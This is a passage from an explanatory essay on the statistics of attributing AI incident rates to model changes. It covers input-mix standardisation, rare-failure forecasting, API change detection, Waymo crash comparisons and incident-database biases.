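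Public records of AI incidents are filtered further, because an incident appears in them only if someone noticed it and then published it. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) coded 18 incidents from 2026 involving agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. They describe their record as "selected by disclosure and by observed departure" and decline to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. If one laboratory publishes more incidents than another, its models may be more dangerous, or it may look harder and be more willing to disclose. No test of the published incidents alone can distinguish these explanations.

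Selection also happens when no incident has worried anyone, because a company tracks many kinds of incident. Suppose it sorts incidents into 200 categories and tests each one for an increase at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, it should expect about ten false alarms per round. It should expect somewhat fewer if counts are very small, because the exact test's false-alarm rate then falls below 5%. If the risk has risen in five categories and the tests have 80% power, it should expect about four true alarms and ten false ones, so less than a third of the alarms would be true.

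The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each category then has to reach 0.00025, which at equal exposure takes a split of 0 against 12 instead of 0 against 5. In categories that see one or two incidents a month, this makes only very large increases detectable.

A better method is to use the first round only to choose which categories to look at, then test those again on incidents that happen afterwards. Climate scientists do something similar when they leave the heatwave that prompted a study out of their estimates. A second test at the 5% level would reduce the ten or so false alarms to an average of 0.5 and keep about three of the four true ones. It needs as much new data as the first test, so the company would wait another 36 weeks to test for a doubling at the agent's failure rate.

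## Telling a changed model from changed inputs

Even when there are enough incidents to show that the rate has risen, the model may not have gotten worse, because the rate also depends on what people ask it to do, which changes all the time. A company with good session logs can often work out how much of a rise comes from the model and how much from changes in what people ask.

The calculation starts by sorting sessions into types. If type $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of use, and the system fails on it with probability $p_j$, the overall incident rate is

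$$R = \sum_j w_j\,p_j.$$

Suppose an assistant fails once in 10,000 ordinary requests and 20 times in 10,000 agent tasks, in which it acts on the customer's computer. Agent tasks are 5% of use. The failures per 10,000 sessions then come to

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 20 = 1.95.$$

A few months later, agent tasks have grown to 20% of use, and the sum is $0.80 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 20 = 4.8$. The incident rate is almost two and a half times as high, even though the model has not changed.

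Suppose that during those months the company also released a new model that is 20% safer on both types. The rate is then 3.84, still nearly double the old rate. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate would blame the new model, but going back to the old model would raise the rate to 4.8.

### Comparing versions on the same mix

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare countries, because a country with many old people has a high death rate even if its hospitals are excellent. They standardise by averaging the death rates for each age group using the same age structure for every country. The company can do the same with failure rates for each type of session, using the same mix for both models. On the old mix, with 5% agent tasks, the old model fails 1.95 times in 10,000 sessions and the new one 1.56 times, a risk ratio of 0.8. On the new mix, the figures are 4.8 and 3.84,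 and the ratio is again 0.8.

The two ratios agree only because the new model is better by the same proportion on both types. Suppose instead that it halves failures on ordinary requests, to 0.5 in 10,000, but raises failures on agent tasks to 25 in 10,000. Its overall failure rate is then 12% lower than its predecessor's on the old mix (1.73 against 1.95) but about 12% higher on the new mix (5.4 against 4.8). The company should use the current mix to decide whether to go back to the old model, because that mix reflects the customers it has now. It should also publish the failure rates by type, so that readers can work out the overall rate for any mix.

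Sorting by type costs data. Detecting a doubling takes about 54 failures, and that now applies to each type separately.

Reweighting individual sessions gives the same result. Each session in the old logs gets a weight equal to its type's share of today's traffic divided by its share of the old traffic, which is 4 for agent tasks and 0.84 for ordinary requests. A million old sessions contained 95 failures on ordinary requests and 100 on agent tasks, so the weighted total is $95 \times 0.84 + 100 \times 4 = 480$. The old model would therefore have had 4.8 failures per 10,000 sessions on today's traffic. This estimate is less precise than a plain count because the heavily weighted failures dominate it. The 195 failures give about the same precision as 138 unweighted ones. If agent tasks had been only 1% of the old traffic, the logs would have held 119 failures, with the precision of about 29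 unweighted ones.

Real sessions differ in hundreds of ways. The usual method is to train a classifier to predict whether a session comes from the old period or the new one, then convert its output into a weight, so that old sessions that look like new ones count for more.

*Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2025) tested reweighting on simulated California wildfires for which the true effect of warming was known. Uncorrected machine-learning predictions had a median error of −0.157 in the logarithm of the risk ratio. Correcting them with reweighted observations brought this to −0.013, but the intervals around the corrected estimates contained the true value only 68% of the time, well below the usual 95%. In the real records, six models with similar accuracy agreed on whether warming had raised or lowered risk over the whole set of extreme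 fire days, but disagreed on two thirds of the individual days. This is a good reason not to use reweighting for a verdict on a single incident.

### Dividing a rise among its causes

In the example the rate rose by 1.89 per 10,000, from $R_0(P) = 1.95$ for the old model on the old mix $P$ to $R_1(Q) = 3.84$ for the new model on the new mix $Q$. How much of the increase came from the mix and how much from the model depends on which is assumed to change first, and nothing in the data favours either order. If the mix changes first, it adds 2.85 and the model then subtracts 0.96. If the model changes first, it subtracts 0.39 and the mix then adds 2.28.

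Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, treat the problem as a cooperative game. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's winnings by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. With the mix and the model as the two players, the share that goes to the mix is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\big[R_0(Q)-R_0(P)\big]+\big[R_1(Q)-R_1(P)\big]\Big) = \tfrac12(2.85+2.28) \approx 2.57,$$

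and the model's share is −0.68. The shares always add up to the whole change, and a player that makes no difference in any order gets zero. With many players the number of combinations grows exponentially, so researchers then have to approximate.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two periods only on inputs common to both. They construct a shared mix $S$, in which each type's share is proportional to $PQ/(P+Q)$, so that a type rare in either period gets little weight. In the example, $S$ contains 8.4% agent tasks. The change then splits into three parts:

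$$\underbrace{R_0(S)-R_0(P)}_{+0.65} \;+\; \underbrace{R_1(S)-R_0(S)}_{-0.52} \;+\; \underbrace{R_1(Q)-R_1(S)}_{+1.76} \;=\; 1.89.$$

The middle part is the change in failure on shared inputs, and the outer two belong to the mix.

| Way of dividing the rise of 1.89 | Due to the mix | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mix changes first | +2.85 | −0.96 |
| Model changes first | +2.28 | −0.39 |
| Shapley value | +2.57 | −0.68 |
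| Shared mix | +2.41 | −0.52 |

All four estimates show that the new model helped, but the largest is two and a half times the smallest. For the model that is better at ordinary requests and worse at agent tasks, even the sign of the effect depends on the order. It is −0.23 if the model changes first and +0.60 if the mix does. The Shapley value averages these to +0.19, which isn't the effect on any mix of customers that the company has had. In a case like that, the rates by type are more useful than the average.

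Both papers hold one model fixed and look for the change in the data that made it less accurate, so neither includes the model among the possible causes. Adding a new model version as another cause would be a small extension, but the published tests don't cover it.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on five datasets. They had introduced the change themselves in three of them, and they report that the method identified the right cause where simpler methods didn't. In a more realistic test, they trained a program to predict deaths among patients in Midwestern intensive care units, after deliberately removing many older patients from the data, and then applied it to only 250 patients in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. When the researchers trained the program on more older patients, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. For images of possible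 tumours from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to differences in the images, and little to any change in how the images relate to the diagnosis. Nobody knows the true division in that case, but the result fits earlier findings about the dataset.

Cai and colleagues trained a program on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Their method attributed about 6 points of the loss to a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment, and about 2 to differences in the population. But the researchers had withheld data on education, which is higher in Maryland. When they included it, the program's accuracy in Maryland also reached 70%.

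### The input that nobody recorded

In the education experiment, the difference came largely from who the people were, but it looked like a change in how employment works because the data had no column for education. Likewise, in an incident investigation, an unrecorded change in the inputs looks like a change in the model.

Suppose the rate of 20 failures per 10,000 agent tasks is an average over two kinds of task. One in ten agent tasks includes permission to delete files, and these tasks fail 110 times per 10,000, while the rest fail 10 times per 10,000. If the share with permission rises to three in ten, the overall rate on agent tasks doubles to 40 per 10,000. A company that logs only "ordinary" and "agent" tasks would standardise correctly for those two categories, find that the failure rate on agent tasks had doubled, and wrongly conclude that the model had become more dangerous.

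More data doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the investigator observes every relevant variable and knows which ones cause which. In one of their examples, a change in either of two mechanisms produces exactly the same loss of accuracy, so the investigator needs outside knowledge to tell which one changed. A two-way split therefore gives an upper limit on how much can be attributed to the recorded input mix, and the remainder could come from the model or from something that wasn't logged.

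### Inputs the baseline never saw

Reweighting fails completely when a type of input is new. If the old logs contain no agent tasks, the weight for those tasks is 20% divided by zero. The method of Zhang and colleagues assumes that anything in the new data could also have occurred in the old, so it doesn't cover this case. Cai and colleagues handle partly new data by giving unfamiliar inputs a separate term. When they trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on everyone, that term correctly accounted for 17.2 points of the loss and the other two for almost none. They say their division of the loss isn't valid if the old and new inputs have nothing in common.

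Even in the successful case, where the losses were traced to unfamiliar inputs, an investigator can't tell from the logs how the old model would have done on them. Finding out requires running the old model on the same inputs, as in a controlled trial of two versions.

OpenAI does something close to this before releasing a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations with identifying details removed, cutting each one off before the assistant's reply, and having the new model write that reply. Since the conversations are the same, a change in the rate of bad replies can't come from a change in the mix of conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four models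 of the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before looking at any usage data, which makes the result much more convincing than if they had fitted the predictions to the data afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the predicted direction of change was right 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half.

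When replaying conversations, it is easier to get the direction of a change right than its size. The conversations are ones people had with an older model, so they leave out customers who come because the new model can do something new. Tasks with tools are the hardest to replay because someone also has to restore the agent's environment. Outsiders usually have no access to the private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, but public collections of chats are a partial substitute.

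### When a failure appears for the first time

A failure that nobody has seen before can appear because use grew, so it isn't proof that the model changed. Suppose that one query in a billion makes a model do something terrible, and that this rate stays constant. At a million queries a day, the chance of getting through a whole year without seeing the failure is 69%. If use then grows to 100 million queries a day, the failure should turn up about every ten days.

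To tell this apart from a real increase, an investigator needs to know how often the old model would have failed at the new volume, which nobody has observed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates it by extrapolation. The method relies on variation in a language model's answers, since a query that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. The probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour is its elicitation probability, $p$. Some queries have a higher $p$ than others even when every answer in a test was safe.

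The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate $p$ for each of, say, 1,000 test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which stretches out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
4. Set $S = 1/n$ to find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert it back into a probability.

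The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. For example, suppose the elicitation probability $p$ is one in a million for the one-in-100 query and one in 10,000 for the one-in-1,000 query. Every tenfold step in rarity along the line through those two points divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5.

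| How rare the query is | Chance that it elicits the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% (forecast) |

A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures, but a million queries would probably include one that the model fails about one time in fifteen.

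Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average and was too low 72% of the time, against 34% for theirs. Forecasts of power-seeking and similar choices in multiple-choice questions were closer, with an average error of 0.05 in the probability.

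The test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same source, and the extrapolation was by at most a factor of 1,000. Most of the measurements were of the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used the same idea as reweighting and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. They altered the model internally so that it often gave harmful answers, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original was to give it. This requires access to the model's internals. From the estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, they could predict the worst cases in the other 70%.

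They also found that rewording a question can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. For one hostile question about gender, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when another model rephrased it. The smaller figure is too low to check by direct sampling, but Phi-4 did give harmful answers to the rephrased questions in ordinary sampling. Any company would classify both questions as the same type. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which studied runaway consumption of computing resources in twelve models, also found that its estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts as well as with the model.

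This sensitivity is a serious problem for the forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method of Jones and colleagues on real user messages marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, chosen as an illustration, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind of input is rare enough to be missing from the test but common enough to appear in deployment, the line does not account for it. They propose training the model until its failures become forecastable, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

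A forecast made before use grew gives investigators a rough idea of when to expect the first failure. If the forecast could be off by a factor of ten or more, only a failure that comes far earlier than forecast is good evidence of a change, and even then the cause may be a new kind of input rather than a changed model.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version on the same questions.

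The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. When they also tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Switching from a model that always says "prime" to one that always says "composite" lowers the score from 100% to 0% on a test made up entirely of primes, but leaves it at 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. The model's behavior had changed, but the all-prime test made that change look like a lost ability.

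The published paper now reports results on primes and composites together, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls sharply, from 84% to 51%. The paper attributes this partly to GPT-4 becoming less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, improved on the same task. Chen and colleagues were therefore right that the service had changed without notice, but the verdict about ability went too far. Narayanan and Kapoor also stressed that a different prompt might have restored the old performance.

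Two snapshots were weak evidence in any case. *ChatLog* (2023) pointed out that such studies compared only a few fixed versions, and instead recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly.

### How outsiders detect silent changes now

Those versions of GPT-4 are obsolete, but companies still use models through a provider's interface, and the provider can change what runs behind it without telling anyone. An outsider can hold the inputs fixed by sending the same prompts repeatedly. If the answers then change by more than chance would explain, the cause is on the provider's side.

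*You've Changed* (2025) collects text from a service at different times and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test also detected subtle hidden instructions added to the prompt, which is useful because a provider can change a system's behaviour without changing the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and 11 deviated. A provider might, for instance, run a compressed copy to save money.

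*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so audit prompts need to look like ordinary use. Cost also makes constant monitoring difficult. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces it by searching for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next words. A tiny change in the model shifts those odds noticeably, so a few short answers reveal it. In the paper's tests, this cost one thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the model's output.

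These tests also detect changes that have nothing to do with safety, so a positive result doesn't show that the risk rose. A negative result can be more informative. If a sensitive test ran throughout the weeks in which a customer's incidents increased and detected no change, the customer should look first at its own traffic and harness.

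## What deployed systems show when use is counted and when it is not

Finding out whether a changed model harms people more often requires counts of both incidents and use. The data on self-driving cars come closest to including both. Companies that operate these cars in the United States must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and the operator of the largest driverless fleet also publishes how many miles its cars drive.

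### The largest driverless fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

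| Outcome of the crash | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The rates and percentages are Waymo's own, and the counts are calculated from them. The intervals here are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known.

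The differences are statistically significant for all three outcomes. Waymo also has enough events to show which types of crash account for the improvement. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. Waymo claims no significant difference for head-on crashes that set off an airbag, with 9 against an expected 13.

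Deaths are still too rare for a verdict. Waymo doesn't report them separately in this comparison, but includes them with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have killed about three people over Waymo's distance. Even a record without a single death would be some 4 million miles short of the 275 million that their test requires. One death would leave the question open, because human drivers would have a 21% chance of doing that well. If Waymo's true death rate is a fifth of the human one, a test with 80% power needs about 580 million miles. The fleet covers about 4 million miles a week, so that is a year and a half away. (The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough standard for city taxis.)

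The number of serious crashes is small. Waymo reported 92% fewer of them than human drivers at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million. Both figures are consistent with three serious crashes, the same number as at 271 million miles. The reduction therefore probably grew because the fleet kept driving without another serious crash. This is good evidence about the fleet as a whole but poor evidence about the newest software.

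If an update doubled the crash risk and the old rate were known, detecting the change would take about as much driving as would produce nine crashes at the old rate. Waymo has two or three injury crashes a week, so detecting a doubling in those would take between three and four weeks. Serious crashes occur at a rate of three in 271 million miles, so detecting a doubling in those would take about four years. To judge whether last month's release made serious crashes more likely, an investigator therefore has to rely on milder crashes and assume that the two rates rise together.

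Publication adds further delay. According to its release notes, Waymo (2025) published crash data through March 2025 on June 12. The serious-injury count also depends on police reports that Waymo has to request, and a crash stays "unknown" in that category until its report arrives. The most recent quarter can therefore look a little safer than it was.

### Compared with whom?

A raw comparison of crash reports would make Waymo look far worse than it is. The company must report any contact that causes damage, and in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's comparison therefore leaves out minor damage and raises the human injury rate to account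 for unreported crashes. That correction is a national estimate with no uncertainty interval of its own. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Comparisons can also mislead when they count different units. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles driven, that is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company counts each of its cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles. If the comparison used crashes instead, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear almost 80% more dangerous.

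Location affects the comparison even more. The human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's San Francisco area and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.86, so its reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates differ. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched the benchmark to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operates. The current figures are also weighted by how much Waymo drives in each part of a city. The weights can't account for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

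Critics can still object that the human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars with poor safety equipment. Waymo accepts that sober drivers or professional taxi drivers would be a stricter standard, but nobody publishes the miles those groups drive. To match Waymo's injury record, drivers in such a group would need to have less than about a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver, which seems very unlikely for any large group. A stricter comparison could therefore shrink Waymo's advantage considerably without removing it. The advantage also applies only to the kind of driving that Waymo does. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways.

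These disputes matter more for smaller fleets, such as Waymo's own in Atlanta. By June 2026 it had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, which the company displays as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about two serious crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. At the human rate, a competitor with one million miles would expect only 0.2 serious crashes and fewer than four injury crashes. Unless its cars were very dangerous, any result would be within the range of chance, and a different benchmark could reverse the verdict.

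If a company also keeps its mileage private, outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. The federal order gives them crash reports but not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. David Zuby, the research chief of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has said he hopes other companies will do the same. Crash counts are also harder to interpret when a human supervises the car, as with Tesla's driver-assistance system and Uber's test cars, because they reflect the supervisor's performance too.

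### What press reports show about the same cars

Most AI systems have no mandatory crash reports, and the public record consists of news stories. One of the largest collections is the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a report and editors review submissions. It accepts alleged harms and near misses if someone can plausibly argue that harm occurred.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The number of reports per incident ranged from one to 58. Most submitters had filed one report, but a handful had filed hundreds each. Developers or deployers had responded to only 5.8% of the incidents added since the editors began recording official responses in 2023. Richards and colleagues conclude that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, and they instead use the database to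 study how companies and the public react to failures.

Self-driving cars offer a way to measure the size of the bias, because the same events also appear in mandatory records. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 75 vehicle incidents from the database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, with the collision reports that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Their method comes from disease surveillance, where counts are also late and incomplete, and makes three corrections.

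1. Delay. The researchers measure how long after an incident its reports appear, then scale up recent months to allow for reports still to come. If only 40% of a month's incidents have usually appeared by now, a count of 2 becomes 5. For vehicles, the average delay was 170 days.
2. Exposure. They divide the count by a measure of use. For cars this is the autonomous mileage that companies must also report to the DMV.
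3. Media attention. They use Google searches for a topic to estimate how far publicity inflates the count. They applied this correction only to deepfakes, on the grounds that bursts of publicity about car crashes are short.

A set of rules then assigns each month of the corrected series to one of six phases, much as health agencies describe an epidemic. An incident type may have no evidence of occurring, be rare, expand rapidly, settle at a high level ("endemic and unmitigated"), settle at a lower level under control, or become rare again. The phase depends on how high the count is compared with its average and whether it is rising.

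The press-based database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123). Shifting the press series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which isn't statistically significant.

Small counts explain some of the weakness in the correlation, but probably not all of it. As an illustration, if the press had picked up one collision in twelve at random, from a monthly total that averaged 9 with a standard deviation of 5, the correlation would have been only about 0.45.

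The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, where chance would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.062. This figure is somewhat harsher than the data deserve. In 46 of the 85 months compared, the database had no incident and the rules assigned "no evidenced occurrence". California had collisions every month, so those 46 months could never match. In the other 39, the phases matched about 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance. That is still poor. (The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months rather than 85, so its exact percentages need some caution.)

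Abraham and colleagues also searched both series for change points, the dates at which the average level shifts. They found three in the press series and five in the DMV series, with only two in common, February 2021 and November 2024. After Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The press-based series rose over the following six months because coverage had surged, so anyone using it to judge the suspension would have concluded that it made things worse.

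The 75 incidents are also an odd mixture. The three that the database rates most severe include one about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and one about allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. None of the 75 has the top severity rating, although they include the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018. This is because the rating measures impact on national security, so it is useless for measuring injuries.

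### A falling rate that may not have fallen

The correction for miles driven covers December 2020 to November 2024, when companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The database has 39 incidents from those years, or 1.67 per million miles. Raw counts were flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that the number of incidents reflects growing deployment rather than increasing risk.

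Over four years, that decline adds up to 1.1 incidents per million miles, which would be most of the average rate, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The 95% interval runs from a steeper fall to a rise of about 0.9 per million miles over the four years, so the data are compatible with cars that became considerably more dangerous. The miles are also all Californian while the incidents come from several jurisdictions, so the calculation overstates the rate by an amount that may have changed over time. In a different model, fitted to all 128 months without mileage, incidents increase by a statistically significant 44% every 37 months. One would expect such an increase if more cars were on the road, and it doesn't measure the risk per mile.

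The paper is right that counts can mislead without mileage, but its own rate is too uncertain to show how safety changed. Waymo's record supports a much firmer answer because it has more miles and better counts. But that answer compares one company with human drivers, and the question here is whether the whole industry's risk changed over time.

### Expert panels, proposed but not tested

Because the automatic procedure failed, Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts decide which phase an incident type is in, using the statistics as one of several inputs. They worked through the vehicle incidents themselves to illustrate how experts might reason. No panel met, although the abstract presents the case study as showing that an informed panel can do this.

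They set aside the Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising, and concentrated on California. They picked three events from the news reports: Waymo's first incident there in February 2016, Cruise's appearance in June 2022, and the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's exit. They say the last two match two of the most important change points in the official record. The nearest DMV change points are December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months before those events. They already had the DMV data when they chose the events, so the match isn't a prediction.

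The reasoning also assumes that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents mostly reflects miles driven. Attribution has to test this assumption. An expert who starts from it can notice when deployment expands but would never detect a software update that made cars less safe. The authors acknowledge that their reasoning identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

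A proper test of expert judgement would give several panels the press reports without the official record, ask each for its phases and dates, and score the answers against the DMV data. It would also need a case in which the risk per mile had risen, to see whether a panel could tell. Expert judgement may well prove useful, because people, unlike a formula, can notice that an incident about Waze doesn't belong in the data. At present, though, the argument for it is only that the alternative failed.

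### Deepfakes, where nobody can count use

No official record exists of the use of deepfake tools, which fabricate images, video or audio of real people. Abraham and colleagues collected 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for use, they took the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that people had given to eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months.

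After adjustment for stars and for Google searches, incidents shifted to a lasting higher level in March 2022, about a year before raw counts surged. The shift remained when the half-life and other settings were changed. But results for the most recent months depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Between February and September 2025, incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month, while the adjusted series fell almost to its historical average because the star count had also grown. The analysis can't determine whether the risk returned to normal or the denominator merely outgrew it. The period since March 2022 is classified as mitigated under the six-phase rules but as unmitigated under the three-phase rules.

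The public rarely sees such qualifications. In early 2026, the database's blog said that deepfake fraud was now a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale.

### An index of incidents per unit of use

In their insurance paper *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile for general-purpose AI. Their index combines several measures of incidents into one number and several measures of use into another, sets both to 1 in 2023, and divides incidents by use.

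The incident side has four components: generative-AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, American lawsuits over generative AI, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company series count events such as notices of illegal content, banned accounts, and reports of child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The use side has five components: ChatGPT users, Google Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens (the units of text that models process), and business spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to offset the larger number of consumer measures.

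By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index 19.26, so incidents had about doubled each year since 2023 while use had more than quadrupled each year. The ratio of incidents to use fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level.

To test whether any one component drove the decline, the researchers left out each in turn. The ratio for 2025 then ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%, so the decline was always at least 69%. When they left out two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 versions. It rose sharply in the remaining one, which left out both the press incidents and the lawsuits and relied on company data alone. The researchers attribute the rise partly to missing 2023 figures in some of the company series.

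These checks show that the result doesn't depend on a particular component, but they can't detect an error that the components share. If the press, the courts and the companies had detected only a fifth as large a share of incidents in 2025 as in 2023, the index would show an 80% decline even if nothing had become safer. For the press, at least, a large drop is quite plausible, since newsrooms can't write 19 times as many stories when AI use grows 19-fold. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the extra attention AI now receives. They point out that company figures are biased in the other direction, because better detection finds more violations, and some of these are harms that the company prevented.

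Measures of use have similar problems. A newer model that reasons at length may use many times as many tokens as an older one to answer the same question, which lowers the ratio of incidents to tokens without making any answer safer. Google's token count also includes AI features that run automatically in its search engine. Business spending on AI grew 25-fold between 2023 and 2025, but a dollar doesn't buy a fixed number of tasks.

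The best-matched comparison in the report pairs OpenAI's moderation figures with messages to ChatGPT, both from one company's service. From 2024 to 2025, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold, so moderation actions and reports per message fell by 12.5%. The full index fell by an average of more than half each year. The difference suggests that much of the 80% comes from combining unlike measures. But the matched pair is weak too, since it covers a single year and depends on how hard OpenAI looked for violations. Trout and colleagues also sensibly removed one bulk deletion of shared links, which would have made the later trend look better. That deletion made up over 80% of OpenAI's own-initiative actions in 2024, so one administrative decision can dominate such a series.

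The trend is based on three annual data points. The report says the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the index shows direction rather than measuring risk. It also warns that the most serious incidents seem to be getting more severe, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. A ratio of counts treats each incident equally, so it could fall while total harm per user rose.

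The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the report's corresponding author, Cristian Trout, made the index. The report argues that insurers should sell explicit cover for AI agents, and the company stands to gain if insurers believe that the risk is manageable. Still, the report publishes its method, its failed sensitivity check and a long list of biases, which makes it easier to trust as a description of the data than as a verdict on safety. It is fair to conclude that reported incidents grew much more slowly than use, but how much safer each use became is unknown.

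### What AI developers publish, and what is missing

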